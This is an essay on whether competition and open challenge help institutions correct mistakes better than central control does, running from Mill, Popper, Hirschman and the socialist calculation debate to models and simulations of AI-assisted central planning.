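# Competition, Open Challenge and the Correction of Institutional Errors

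## What it takes for an institution to correct a mistake

Governments, companies, courts and laboratories all act on beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Error correction means noticing that a belief or policy is wrong and changing it. A long tradition in economics and political philosophy holds that institutions do this better when rivals can act on different beliefs and outsiders can challenge the people in charge. Critics answer that rivals can all be wrong together, and that some mistakes do too much harm for anyone to learn from them. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a few companies train the most capable systems, and governments must decide who may build them and who checks the builders' claims.

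Suppose a country will need 1.2 million pairs of boots for a hard winter. If a ministry sets production in June and trusts a forecast of mild weather, it might order only 900,000. If a thousand separately owned shops place their own orders but rely on the same forecast, they might order about 900 pairs each, which comes to the same total. Either way, the country is 300,000 pairs short when the snow comes. If the shopkeepers had guessed independently, some would have ordered too many and others too few, and their errors would have partly cancelled. But they made correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same cases, so the extra judges helped very little.

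### Four steps from error to correction

The shortage can end only if someone notices it, the news reaches a person who can act, that person has a reason to act, and the change comes before the damage is irreversible.

Noticing a mistake is harder than it looks. A shopkeeper who ordered 900 pairs and sold 900 pairs may conclude that she ordered the right number, because her books don't record the customers who stayed at home after hearing that she had run out. A clerk in a ministry depot can make the same mistake.

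Suppose both of them do notice. In the shop, the person who sees the empty shelf also places the orders, and she tells the factory by ordering more and offering a better price. Friedrich Hayek's case for markets, that prices pass on knowledge no single person holds, concerns this link. The depot clerk has to write to a district office, which writes to a regional office, and the officials at each one would rather report that the plan is going well. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that even a well-meaning dictator has this problem. Authoritarian rule must discourage criticism, so the dictator will not easily hear complaints about his measures, and without them he can hardly find out whether the measures do what he intended.

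An institution also needs a motive to correct its mistakes. A shopkeeper with a rival across the street loses sales every day she leaves a mistake uncorrected. If hers is the only shop in the valley, she loses much less, because her customers have to wait. The official who signed the June order may lose more by admitting the error than by letting it continue. Popper expected this reluctance to grow with the size of the plan, because people who have made great sacrifices for a blueprint become attached to it and powerful interests come to depend on its success.

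Finally, the correction has to come in time. If the factories need six weeks, boots ordered in December arrive in January, but boots ordered in February arrive with the thaw, after people have lost toes to frostbite. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem in 1980. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow.

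An institution corrects a mistake only if every step succeeds, so doing one step well does not make up for failing at another. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole process would succeed only about 41% of the time. A ministry with excellent statistics and no honest reporting line may do worse than one that is mediocre at both.

### Who corrects, and how

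The shops in the example correct the error largely through competition, in which independent parties act on different beliefs and gain or lose resources by the results. Contestation is open challenge to a claim or decision, by argument, vote, lawsuit, audit or publication, which the decision-maker must answer. Free societies tend to have both, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other. If a thousand shopkeepers forbade their assistants to question an order and sued any newspaper that criticised their boots, they would still be competing, and those who had ordered enough would still take customers from the others. The ministry has no rivals, but it could publish its estimate in June, invite bootmakers and meteorologists to challenge it, and reply to them before the orders go out.

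Central control, in which one body decides, therefore differs from unchanging control, in which nobody can revise a decision, whoever made it. If every shop in a trade still orders what its founder ordered, control of the trade is dispersed but unchanging. In Soviet Russia, a central body did change course. After the economic breakdown that followed "war communism", Lenin's New Economic Policy brought back money, markets, unequal incomes and private property. Popper counted this as a kind of piecemeal reform, carried out by people who had not worked out its principles. The reversal came only after the breakdown, so the case also shows that a central body may correct a mistake only after serious harm.

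Correction can happen through learning or selection. In learning, the party that held the wrong belief changes it, as when the shopkeeper sees her error and orders more. In selection, parties with wrong beliefs lose resources or disappear, even if nobody changes their mind or understands what went wrong. Suppose 600 of the thousand shopkeepers always expect mild winters and 400 always expect hard ones, and half of the first group go bankrupt after a bad season. The share of shops prepared for a hard winter rises from 40% to 57%, although no one has learned anything. But selection rewards whoever was right this time, whether for good reasons or by luck, and a run of mild winters would undo the improvement.

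A sole ministry cannot go through selection of that sort, but its minister can, and Popper's theory of democracy rests on this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he replaced the question of who should rule with how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued elections because they remove such rulers without bloodshed, not because he thought the majority is usually right. He also preferred two-party systems, because voters can tell whom to blame and the losing party then has to examine its own mistakes. Selecting rulers is therefore supposed to help parties learn. *Karl Popper* objects that even in the two-party United States, one party seldom holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so voters often cannot tell whom to blame.

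### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how the people an organisation serves let it know that something is wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A customer whose boots split uses exit if she buys her next pair from another shop, and voice if she goes back and shows the shopkeeper the split sole.

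Exit takes little effort and is hard to ignore, but the shopkeeper cannot tell from a fall in sales whether the trouble is the soles, the price or the new assistant. Voice can provide that detail, but it takes more effort and depends on somebody listening. The ministry's customers have no exit unless a black market appears, so correction depends entirely on voice.

Adding exit does not always help. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railways, which went on performing badly although trucks competed with them for freight. He reasoned that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained most, had switched to trucks, while public money covered the railway's losses, so their exit did not hurt the managers. He also described how competition can fail among private firms when their errors are correlated. If all of them sell a similarly defective product, each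 loses unhappy customers to the others and gains the others' unhappy customers in return, so no firm's revenue falls and the switching does not signal the defect.

### Mill on silencing opinion

Voice needs protection from the people it annoys, and John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for protecting it in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an opinion the authorities want to suppress may be true. They deny this, but they are fallible, and if they refuse to hear the opinion because they feel sure it is false, they treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. Mill observed that almost everyone admits to being fallible in general, but very few people take precautions against being wrong in a particular case.

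Mill considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be able to ban falsehoods they judge dangerous. He replied that there is a great difference between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, and assuming its truth in order to prevent refutation. In the boot example, the minister may act on the estimate of 900,000, but he may not also forbid the newspapers to print a higher one, because his only ground for confidence was that nobody had successfully challenged his estimate. He also cannot justify the ban by arguing that public doubt about the boot supply would be harmful whether or not the estimate is right. Mill answered that the harmfulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, and needs discussion just as much.

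Mill argues that people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, "not by experience alone", because someone has to work out what the experience means. If shops run out of boots in January, the cause might be a bad forecast, hoarding, or boots held in the wrong towns, and each calls for a different remedy.

Mill's argument is hard to fault as a case against claiming certainty while silencing critics, but it is weaker as a prediction that open discussion will get things right. Mill thought that wrong opinions gradually yield to fact and argument, and his main evidence was that human affairs are not in a worse state. He also thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge any matter that is not self-evident. Later critics of the "marketplace of ideas" have focused on the tension between these two beliefs.

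### Popper on small reforms

Being open to criticism is of limited use if nothing can be changed afterwards. Popper asked what sort of policy leaves room for change. He contrasted "Utopian engineering", which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal engineering", which alters one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts. If a piecemeal reform goes wrong, the damage is not very great and readjustment is not very difficult.

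The size of a reform affects the earlier steps as well. A reformer has some hope of tracing an effect to its cause only if he doesn't change everything at once. Sweeping change also inconveniences so many people for so long that he must ignore most complaints, including reasonable ones. Over a long project even the goal may change, so that steps already taken lead away from it. Popper rejected the claim that real knowledge requires large experiments, answering that people run small ones under realistic conditions all the time, such as when they open a new shop.

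He conceded that engineers successfully design entire factories in advance, because they draw on a long record of earlier mistakes and adjustments. Wholesale planning can work within the range of such experience. For example, a ministry that has supplied boots for forty winters is better placed to plan ahead than one supplying them for the first time.

Econlib's *fine tuning policy* offers a counterexample in the American health care system, which many people agree has serious flaws and which grew out of the step-by-step reform that Popper recommended. His defenders can say that he also required reformers to compare the results they expected with the results they got, and that adding new programmes without reviewing the earlier ones falls short of this. They may be right, but then keeping reforms small is not enough to ensure correction, since even a modest reform acquires beneficiaries who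 will fight its repeal. The term "piecemeal" is also rather loose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal while he was writing his two main political books.

### Surviving the mistake

These arguments all depend on the system surviving its mistakes. Selection among boot shops works because the trade continues when some of them go bankrupt. Hirschman noted that a declining firm needs some customers to leave, which alerts it to the problem, and others to stay, which keeps it in business while it responds. Mill held that wrong opinions yield gradually, which assumes there is time, and Popper favored small reforms so that a failed one would do little harm.

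In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what happens when the condition fails. He separated endurable disasters, which victims can recover from or learn to live with, from terminal ones, which destroy or permanently cripple them. He also classified risks by scope, as personal, local or global. A bankruptcy, for example, is terminal for the shop but endurable for the trade. A disaster that is both global and terminal leaves nobody to benefit from the lesson, so trial and error cannot deal with it. Bostrom's candidates for such a disaster included a superintelligent machine whose makers had mistakenly given it the wrong goals. Trial and error also fails under lock-in, a less violent outcome in which a decision, value or distribution of power can no longer practically be reversed.

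Bostrom concluded that such risks call for foresight and decisive preventive action, and that markets may supply too little prevention because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. This is a serious argument for central authority. Having more independent actors can increase the danger. If ten firms each independently run a 1% chance of causing a terminal disaster, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, and later selection among the firms cannot undo it.

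It is a weaker argument against contestation. People can dispute a forecast of catastrophe before the event, and Mill's warning about certainty applies most strongly when an authority acts on foresight alone, because experience has not tested its belief. But without experience, people have little evidence to argue from. Milder versions of a disaster sometimes help, as small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the odds of large ones, but Bostrom found no precedent for most of the risks on his list.

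Collingridge advised keeping options open when a technology might go wrong. Genus and Stirling report his view that many small units of production leave more choices than a few very large ones tied to specialised, expensive infrastructure. That holds as long as each unit's failure stays contained. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objected that ease of correction carries high control costs, which depend on the expense of monitoring, the harm an error does and the time needed to correct it.

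### Measuring correction

Arrangements can be compared on three measures: accuracy, or how close their beliefs come to the truth; how quickly they correct errors; and how much harm the errors do before they are corrected. An arrangement can do better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose the ministry had employed better forecasters and fallen short by only 100,000 pairs, but took twelve weeks to make up the difference, while the shops fell short by 300,000 and took four. The ministry would be more accurate but slower to correct its error, and either shortfall would add up to 1.2 million weeks that someone went without boots. If frostbite sets in after the fifth week, the shops' error does less harm, though the ministry may still do better overall if its forecasters also keep it from ordering too many boots in mild years.

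Each kind of evidence about these measures has its own strengths and limits. A theory or formal model can establish what follows from its assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause, but under artificial conditions. Popper agreed with his Utopian opponents that a trial of socialism in one isolated village would reveal little about socialism in a normal society. Historical evidence covers whole systems at full scale, where many causes change at once and nobody can rerun events. Field studies measure working institutions, though those that adopt a practice often differ in other ways from those that do not. A case report can establish that a particular error occurred and how people found it, but not how common such errors are, and the organisation that made the mistake often writes the report.

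## The theoretical argument about prices, planning and dispersed knowledge

The best-known theoretical dispute about central control is the socialist calculation debate. It concerns central planning, in which one authority allocates an economy's resources by instruction, without market prices for capital goods such as machines, steel and railway track. The debate began with the claim that such an authority could not tell whether it was making mistakes. It has revived because AI might supply the knowledge and computing power that earlier planners lacked.

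### Accounts without prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) described a state that owns every factory, mine and railway but lets citizens swap their rations. If smokers trade five cigarettes for a cigar, that becomes the cigar's price, and the state learns something about what people want. But the state owns every blast furnace, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no price.

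Mises thought this gap would severely hamper the planners. Suppose they are considering a new railway. It would save coal, wagons and drivers' time on some routes, but use up steel, machines and builders' time. In a market economy, an engineer can convert all of these into money and subtract the costs from the savings. The planners have only a list of tonnes and hours that they can't add up, so they have to base their decision on vague estimates.

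He allowed that planners might judge correctly what people need. Anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and a government can decide whether it would rather have wine or oil. The difficulty is choosing among the many ways to produce either one.

Some Marxists proposed counting everything in hours of labour. Mises replied with an example of two products that each take ten hours in total. One needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract, while the other needs nine hours and one unit. The first uses twice as much of the material, but accounts kept in labour hours would show no difference between the two products, even if the material were scarce.

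Prices also help people judge a decision after it is made. A manufacturer who cannot cover his costs learns that other people have found better uses for the same materials. Planners would get no such signal, so Mises concluded that the success of an economic change could be "neither appraised in advance nor later retrospectively determined". If he was right, mistakes would go uncorrected because nobody would notice them.

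Mises allowed some exceptions. A farming household can manage without prices because one person can survey everything it does. An economy in which nothing ever changed could keep repeating the proportions it had inherited from an earlier market. State enterprises within a market economy can calculate too, because they buy at market prices and can copy the improvements that private firms make. For the same reason, the divisions of a large company can keep separate accounts. So a big company that plans everything internally and succeeds does not refute Mises, as long as it gets its prices from outside.

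### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could have prices without private owners. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that balancing supply and demand in a socialist economy means solving a system of simultaneous equations, whose solution includes a price for every good. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. Lange proposed finding the prices by trial and error instead.

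Jacek Kochanowicz described the scheme in his introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Households buy consumer goods freely. A Central Planning Board sets the prices of all inputs and decides how much the economy invests. Managers of state enterprises must treat those prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and set output so that the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand.

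Suppose the board prices steel at 100 roubles a tonne, and factories order 12 million tonnes while the mills offer 10 million. The board then tries 110 roubles. Some factories switch to timber and some mills reopen old furnaces, so orders and supply both come to 11 million tonnes without anyone on the board having to know which factories could use timber.

This is a real procedure for correcting errors, and it answers the strict form of Mises's claim. If the board's price for steel is too low, a shortage reveals the mistake. Lange also expected socialism to distribute income more equally, since nobody would live off capital, and to protect long-term investment from swings in business opinion. In an essay nearly thirty years later, however, he acknowledged that he had assumed the adjustments would settle down. They might instead overshoot repeatedly.

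Hayek's objections, as Kochanowicz reports them, concerned the managers. He asked what would motivate them to find the cheapest method and what would stop them from cheating. To check their work, the board would need inspectors who could calculate what each factory's costs would have been under methods it did not use.

In Lange's scheme, the planning board uses shortages and gluts to detect wrong prices, but these do not reveal wasteful methods. If every steel mill uses the same wasteful furnace, the board can still find a price at which supply equals demand and see no sign of the waste. A competitor with a better furnace would expose it by selling steel more cheaply. Lange's scheme instead requires someone inside the state sector to propose the better furnace and someone else to approve the investment.

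### Hayek's tin example

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected to the way both sides had framed the problem, arguing that no single mind could ever have all the facts needed to work out the best use of resources. He granted that a mind with all the facts would be able to work it out by logic, and would do so by attaching a numerical index, much like a price, to each scarce resource.

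Hayek had in mind dispersed knowledge, meaning relevant facts that are scattered among many people and that no one holds in full. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, a foreman knows which machine is idle this week, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone by the end of the month. Hayek conceded that a committee of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he thought such knowledge was only a small part of what an economy uses. Better statistics would not capture the rest, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may decide what someone should do with them.

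The people on the spot, by contrast, know their own circumstances but not what is happening elsewhere. Hayek used tin to show how prices help them. Suppose that somewhere in the world a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer, and the few people who know about the change directly bid up the price. A cannery owner who doesn't know what happened sees the higher price and uses less tin. Some buyers switch to substitutes, which raises the prices of those substitutes and affects the people who already use them, and so on. Tens of thousands of people use less tin without anyone ordering them to, and hardly any of them know why it became scarcer.

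Hayek wrote that prices work less well when they are rigid and that adjustments probably never reach the ideal of economic theory. The brevity he admired is also a limitation, because the cannery owner cannot tell from a high price whether the shortage will last a month or ten years, and she may need to know that before she buys new machinery.

The tin example alone does not refute Lange. His board would also see orders for tin exceed supply and raise the price. The two systems differ in who notices the shortage, how long the adjustment takes, and how finely prices reflect differences between lots of tin. A board that revised its official prices every month would do badly on all three counts, but one with a direct connection to every warehouse might do much better, which is why computers seemed so promising to Lange.

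### Facts that do not exist yet

In his later essay, Lange wrote that he would now give the equations to a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He said that it was slow and prone to cycles, and that its price changes made some people richer and others poorer before it reached an answer. He still saw a use for it where the equations were too large for any computer, and he thought it should be used to confirm forecasts about consumer goods.

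This answers the objection that there is too much data to compute. It only partly answers Hayek's 1945 argument, because someone still has to collect the data, including facts that people may not be able to put into words. It does not address the argument in Hayek's 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), which described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. A race would be a waste of effort if we already knew who was fastest, and competition would be wasteful if anyone already had the data that economic theory takes as given.

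A planner deciding whether to produce the first felt-lined boot could ask every household about its present boots, measure every foot and record every sale, and still not know how many people would pay extra for felt. The households don't know either, because they have never worn such a boot. Nor does anyone know what the boot will cost to make once a workshop has made ten thousand pairs and found the quick way to stitch them. No computer can collect these facts, because they don't exist until someone makes the boots and tries to sell them.

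Hayek concluded that competition is beneficial partly because it disappoints people's expectations. For example, a shopkeeper who expects to sell 200 items at a certain price but sells only 40 changes her plans. He described this as negative feedback, the principle by which a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. He admitted that the procedure costs a good deal, and that an economy could produce more if someone could feed all the knowledge that people have or could acquire into a single computer. But he thought it unfair to judge markets against a standard that nobody knows how to reach.

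Hayek acknowledged a difficulty with his argument: if we use competition only where we do not know the facts, we cannot check how many of them it uncovered. An experimenter could set up a contest whose answer she already knew, but Hayek thought the result would be of little interest. He held that we can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not. His case therefore depends more heavily on the history of planned economies.

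Lange noticed the same feature but drew the opposite lesson. In the later essay, he pointed out that creating a television industry leads to demand for television sets, not the other way round. Today's prices therefore cannot guide long-term investment, because the investment will change incomes, techniques and wants. He concluded that planners should choose a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income, and use mathematical programming to calculate the future prices consistent with it.

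Lange and Hayek agree that the relevant facts about a new product such as television do not exist in advance. But Lange's calculation needs figures for future costs and techniques, so someone has to guess them, and the two men disagree about whose guesses an economy should act on. Lange's plan has the whole country invest according to one set of guesses, whereas competing firms can bet on different ones, though this duplicates effort and leads to some bankruptcies. Hayek's argument is strongest for things that nobody has tried. The single plan may well be cheaper when costs are fairly predictable, as with a second power station built to the same design.

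### How much talking an efficient allocation takes

Part of Hayek's 1945 argument now has a mathematical form. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) measured how many bits of information people must send for goods to be allocated well. Their simpler setting has n people and n goods. Each person wants one item and privately knows which items would do, and the aim is to give as many people as possible an item they want. In the centralised version, everyone sends one message at the same time to a planner, who must decide from those messages alone. In the interactive version, people communicate over several rounds and respond to what has happened so far.

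Suppose a planner must assign a million goods to a million people. Naming one good takes about 20 bits, and a complete list, with a yes or no for each good, takes a million bits. With everyone's complete list, the planner could work out a perfect assignment. If each person instead names only one acceptable good, chosen at random, the planner can guarantee only a result within a factor of about 1,000 (the square root of a million) of the best assignment. The three researchers proved that somewhat longer messages do not help much. Someone who would accept any of 500 goods does not know which of them many other people also want, so she can't tell which part of her list the planner needs.

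An auction avoids this problem. All prices start at zero. In each round, everyone without an item names the good that offers them the best deal at current prices, choosing at random among ties. Each named good goes to one of the people who named it, even if someone else held it before, and its price rises slightly. As prices rise, people with many alternatives switch to other goods, leaving the contested ones to people with few alternatives. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. Ignoring constant factors, about 80 rounds of 20 bits each bring the expected result within a factor of 1.5 of the best, so each person sends about 1,600 bits instead of a million.

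Even a little interaction helps. With k rounds, the guaranteed factor is roughly n raised to the power 1/(k + 1), which for a million people is 1,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with five.

Dobzinski and colleagues found a similar gap when people value bundles of goods and no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts. If everyone reports only once, the messages must be exponentially long to guarantee a total value within a factor of about m^(1/4) of the best, where m is the number of items. An interactive procedure with many rounds and far shorter messages achieves at least half of the best total value.

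These theorems support Hayek on a narrower point than it may seem, because back-and-forth exchange reduces the communication needed whoever runs it. Lange's board also interacts, since it announces prices, receives orders and then announces new prices. Dobzinski and colleagues set such schemes aside in a footnote because they can essentially simulate a market. The result counts against a ministry that collects forms once a year and then issues its plan, but not against an AI planner that exchanges messages with every household throughout the day.

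The setting also leaves out the hardest parts of the problem. The list of goods is fixed and everyone knows from the start which goods they want, so nobody has anything to discover. The researchers left open how well such procedures would work if people lied about their wants to get a better deal.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens two old reasons for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. The first is that those people hold tacit knowledge, know-how they can use but cannot fully put into words. The second is that no headquarters has been able to process everything its branches know. Their model comes from the economic theory of the firm, in which asset ownership matters because contracts cannot cover every situation.

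A simple example has two cafés, each with a manager, and a headquarters. Everyone first makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager spending her evenings learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds, and each person's share depends partly on what she could earn if some of the others dropped out. (Formally, they divide the surplus by the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble.) A manager who owns her café can run it alone, so she gains from knowing the neighbourhood even if headquarters drops out. If headquarters owns the café, she can't run it without them, so she has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood.

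Two quantities decide which form of ownership is better:

- The coordination gain λ is at least 1. It is the factor by which an extra unit of effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together and not just one.
- Local autonomy α lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the return on her effort that a manager can achieve alone, compared with what she achieves together with headquarters.

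Let v be the return on a little extra effort when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. Part of her incentive comes from the case in which all three parties cooperate, and it is the same under either form of ownership, so it cancels. What remains under central ownership is λv/6. Under local ownership it is v/6 for working with headquarters, plus αv/2 for the fallback of working alone. The manager therefore tries harder under central ownership if

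λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much incentive to make an effort when it owns everything, so central ownership produces the larger surplus when this condition holds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also produce more when λ is below the threshold. If managers can achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any coordination gain satisfies the condition. If they can achieve half (α = 0.5), joint direction has to make effort more than two and a half times as productive (λ > 2.5) to satisfy it.

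All this assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If it cannot, the managers should own their cafés instead, however large the coordination gain might have been. Suppose headquarters owns both kitchens but only the first manager cooperates. The second kitchen is useless without the second manager's knowledge, so owning it adds nothing to what headquarters and the first manager can do together. Central ownership would then take away the managers' fallback without strengthening anyone's incentives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

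In the model, AI makes knowledge transferable. Software can digitise old records, and an AI model can learn a skilled worker's habits from recordings of her work. AI can also find patterns that no human would have spotted, as in fraud detection. Hayek's shopkeeper knew about his surplus stock and his customers' tastes before any distant executive did, but analysts at Walmart's headquarters, with detailed data from every till, may now know more than the local manager. Once such knowledge is transferable, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. AI can also transfer headquarters' expertise to the branches, which may make local control workable where it was not before, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect central control to keep its advantage where coordination matters a great deal.

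They then extend the model to N sites, of which headquarters can process only K. It obtains the coordination gain only at those K sites, and managers of the others lose their fallback without getting anything for it. If all the sites are alike, central ownership wins when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 11 sites and α = 0.5, the part in brackets equals 1.6. If headquarters can process only one site, central ownership needs a coordination gain above 17.6 to pass the test, which is hard to imagine. The threshold falls to 3.52 if headquarters can process five sites and to 1.6 if it can process all eleven. If joint direction doubles the return on effort, central ownership passes once headquarters can process nine sites. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises K, the number of sites headquarters can process, because models can read hundreds or thousands of pages at once, look up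 facts in large databases and work faster at lower cost.

### What has happened in shops so far

Their early evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. One of its founders said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters came to decide what each store would stock.

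Industry figures are consistent with this. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest more in information technology also tend to grow larger.

Much of this happened before modern AI existed, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge when they caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. The evidence shows that companies find it profitable to centralise decisions when data can travel, but not that central managers notice and correct their mistakes sooner. Concentration has other possible causes, such as cheaper transport or lax merger policy. Walmart also fits one of Mises's exceptions, since it buys at market prices and will lose customers to rivals if its managers misjudge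 what those customers want. Its record is therefore little evidence of how an economy run from a single headquarters would perform.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep control dispersed. Machines may continue to struggle with rare cases on which they have little data, and with tastes unique to one person. Distance causes delays, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself. Even AI agents cannot write contracts that cover every contingency, so they may need their own rights to act when something unexpected happens. Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing can limit centralisation, and people may simply want a human judge or therapist. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, and they warn that economic centralisation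 can lead to concentrated political power.

### A headquarters that is never wrong

The model has no variable for a mistaken belief at headquarters. Once headquarters processes a site, the return on effort there is multiplied by λ, which is at least 1, so joint direction can be useless but not harmful. Production also happens only once, so nobody can learn from a mistake and correct it. Ownership affects the result only through how hard people try. These simplifications are reasonable for a paper about incentives, but they mean that we cannot use the model to judge whether central or dispersed control corrects errors better.

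Suppose that headquarters directs all 11 cafés according to a theory about what customers want. If the theory is right, joint direction doubles the return on effort. If it is wrong, the return falls to a fifth of its normal level. The average gain drops below the threshold of 1.6 once headquarters is wrong more than about 22% of the time. A headquarters with a good but imperfect theory could therefore appear clearly better in the original model but fail the test in this one.

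Local managers make mistakes too. Suppose headquarters and each manager are all wrong 20% of the time. Central and local control then produce the same number of badly run cafés on average. But under central control, all 11 go wrong together one time in five. If the managers err independently, the chance of that is about one in fifty million. In a typical year under local control, two or three cafés do badly while the others do well, so everyone can see that something in those two or three needs to change. When all 11 follow the same mistaken theory, there are no better-run cafés to compare them with, and poor sales might just as well be due to the weather.

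Two complications weaken the numerical case for local control. If the managers all ask the same AI system for advice, their errors will be correlated, and 11 separate owners will offer little more protection than one headquarters. Headquarters can also create variety on purpose, for example by trying a new menu in two cafés and comparing their sales with the rest. Central ownership therefore still allows learning, but headquarters chooses which ideas to try and judges the results, so a manager who thinks the whole theory is wrong has no café of her own where she can test her view.

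### Can a planner find out what nobody has tried?

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* answers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, and other optimists about AI, more directly in Hayek's own terms. It says they misstate the case for decentralisation and blur the differences between kinds of knowledge, and it makes two main arguments.

One argument is about tacit knowledge. A bank manager talks to a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong but could not list the cues that alerted her. An AI developer might train a system on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record, and that choice already requires the judgement the system is supposed to learn. Cosmos Institute holds that such a system can never become fully independent of human judgement, even in principle.

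This argument does not establish its conclusion. The essay itself notes that cars now drive themselves, although the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. It replies that driving is a simpler matter of seeing and moving, while lending involves interpreting people. That may be so, but it shows only that lending is harder, and AI has overcome many such difficulties quickly. Besides, a system that predicts defaults better than the bank manager would be enough to justify moving the decision to the centre, even if its designers had used their own judgement to choose what it records.

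The other argument, which is harder to answer, is that some knowledge does not exist until someone acts. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 because its co-founder Akio Morita wanted it, although others in the company objected and market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so more data about what consumers said they wanted before the launch would have made planners more confident in the wrong answer.

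Yet the Walkman does not quite show that only markets can make such discoveries, because Morita was at the top of a hierarchy and overruled his own researchers. A planner with the same hunch could have ordered the same product. Competition has the advantage when the person in charge has the wrong hunch. If Morita had believed the survey, an engineer who disagreed could have taken the idea to another company or started one. In a planned economy, she would have had to persuade a planning board that had already seen the survey.

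An AI planner could narrow this gap by financing thousands of small trials, including some that its own forecasts reject. Its discovery procedure would then be much like the one Hayek described, except for who may start a trial and who decides that it has failed. Cosmos Institute warns that a society that dismantles its price system makes an irreversible bet on behalf of everyone, whereas an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses her own capital. That is a good reason to try AI planning in one sector first and keep market prices in the others for comparison, but not to expect every such trial to fail.

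### A simulated contest

A computer simulation can put a planner and a market in the same artificial world, which never happens in history. Fernández Salguero (2026) ran such a comparison and then criticised it in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. Each simulated world has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. A table records how much of each sector's product the other sectors use up, since sectors such as steel and machinery need each other's products.

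The planner sees a noisy estimate of demand, uses the table to work out how much each sector must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust their output to expected profits over ten rounds, while prices rise in sectors with unmet demand. A third system, which Fernández Salguero calls the meta-market, adds smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate part of the program scores each system on 11 kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. The weights on these losses vary at random because people disagree about how much each matters.

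The planner won every time. The table gives the average losses, where lower is better.

| Simulated worlds | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 worlds held back for testing | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 additional worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

A search for conditions in which the meta-market would outperform the planner found none, although the search took only 18 steps in each of five kinds of world. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the market and 67% for the meta-market.

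Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence for planning, and the program's design supports the warning. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in a typical world 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm. No firm may enter those sectors, however high the price goes, which makes the program a poor model of competition. The planner, by contrast, sets a production target for every sector without paying to build anything there.

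Other features favour the planner too. It has the exact table of production requirements, the capacity of every sector and a summary of the local information that Hayek thought no centre could collect. Its estimates of demand are off by only about 3% on average. The program fixes the planner's violations of rights at zero, even in a crisis. The program also compares the planner's total output with what households want, so it counts steel used up by other factories as if it had reached consumers. The planner follows a rule that protects essential goods in a crisis, while the market has no emergency stocks, rationing or public purchasing aimed at them. The fuel crisis may therefore have tested that rule more than planning itself.

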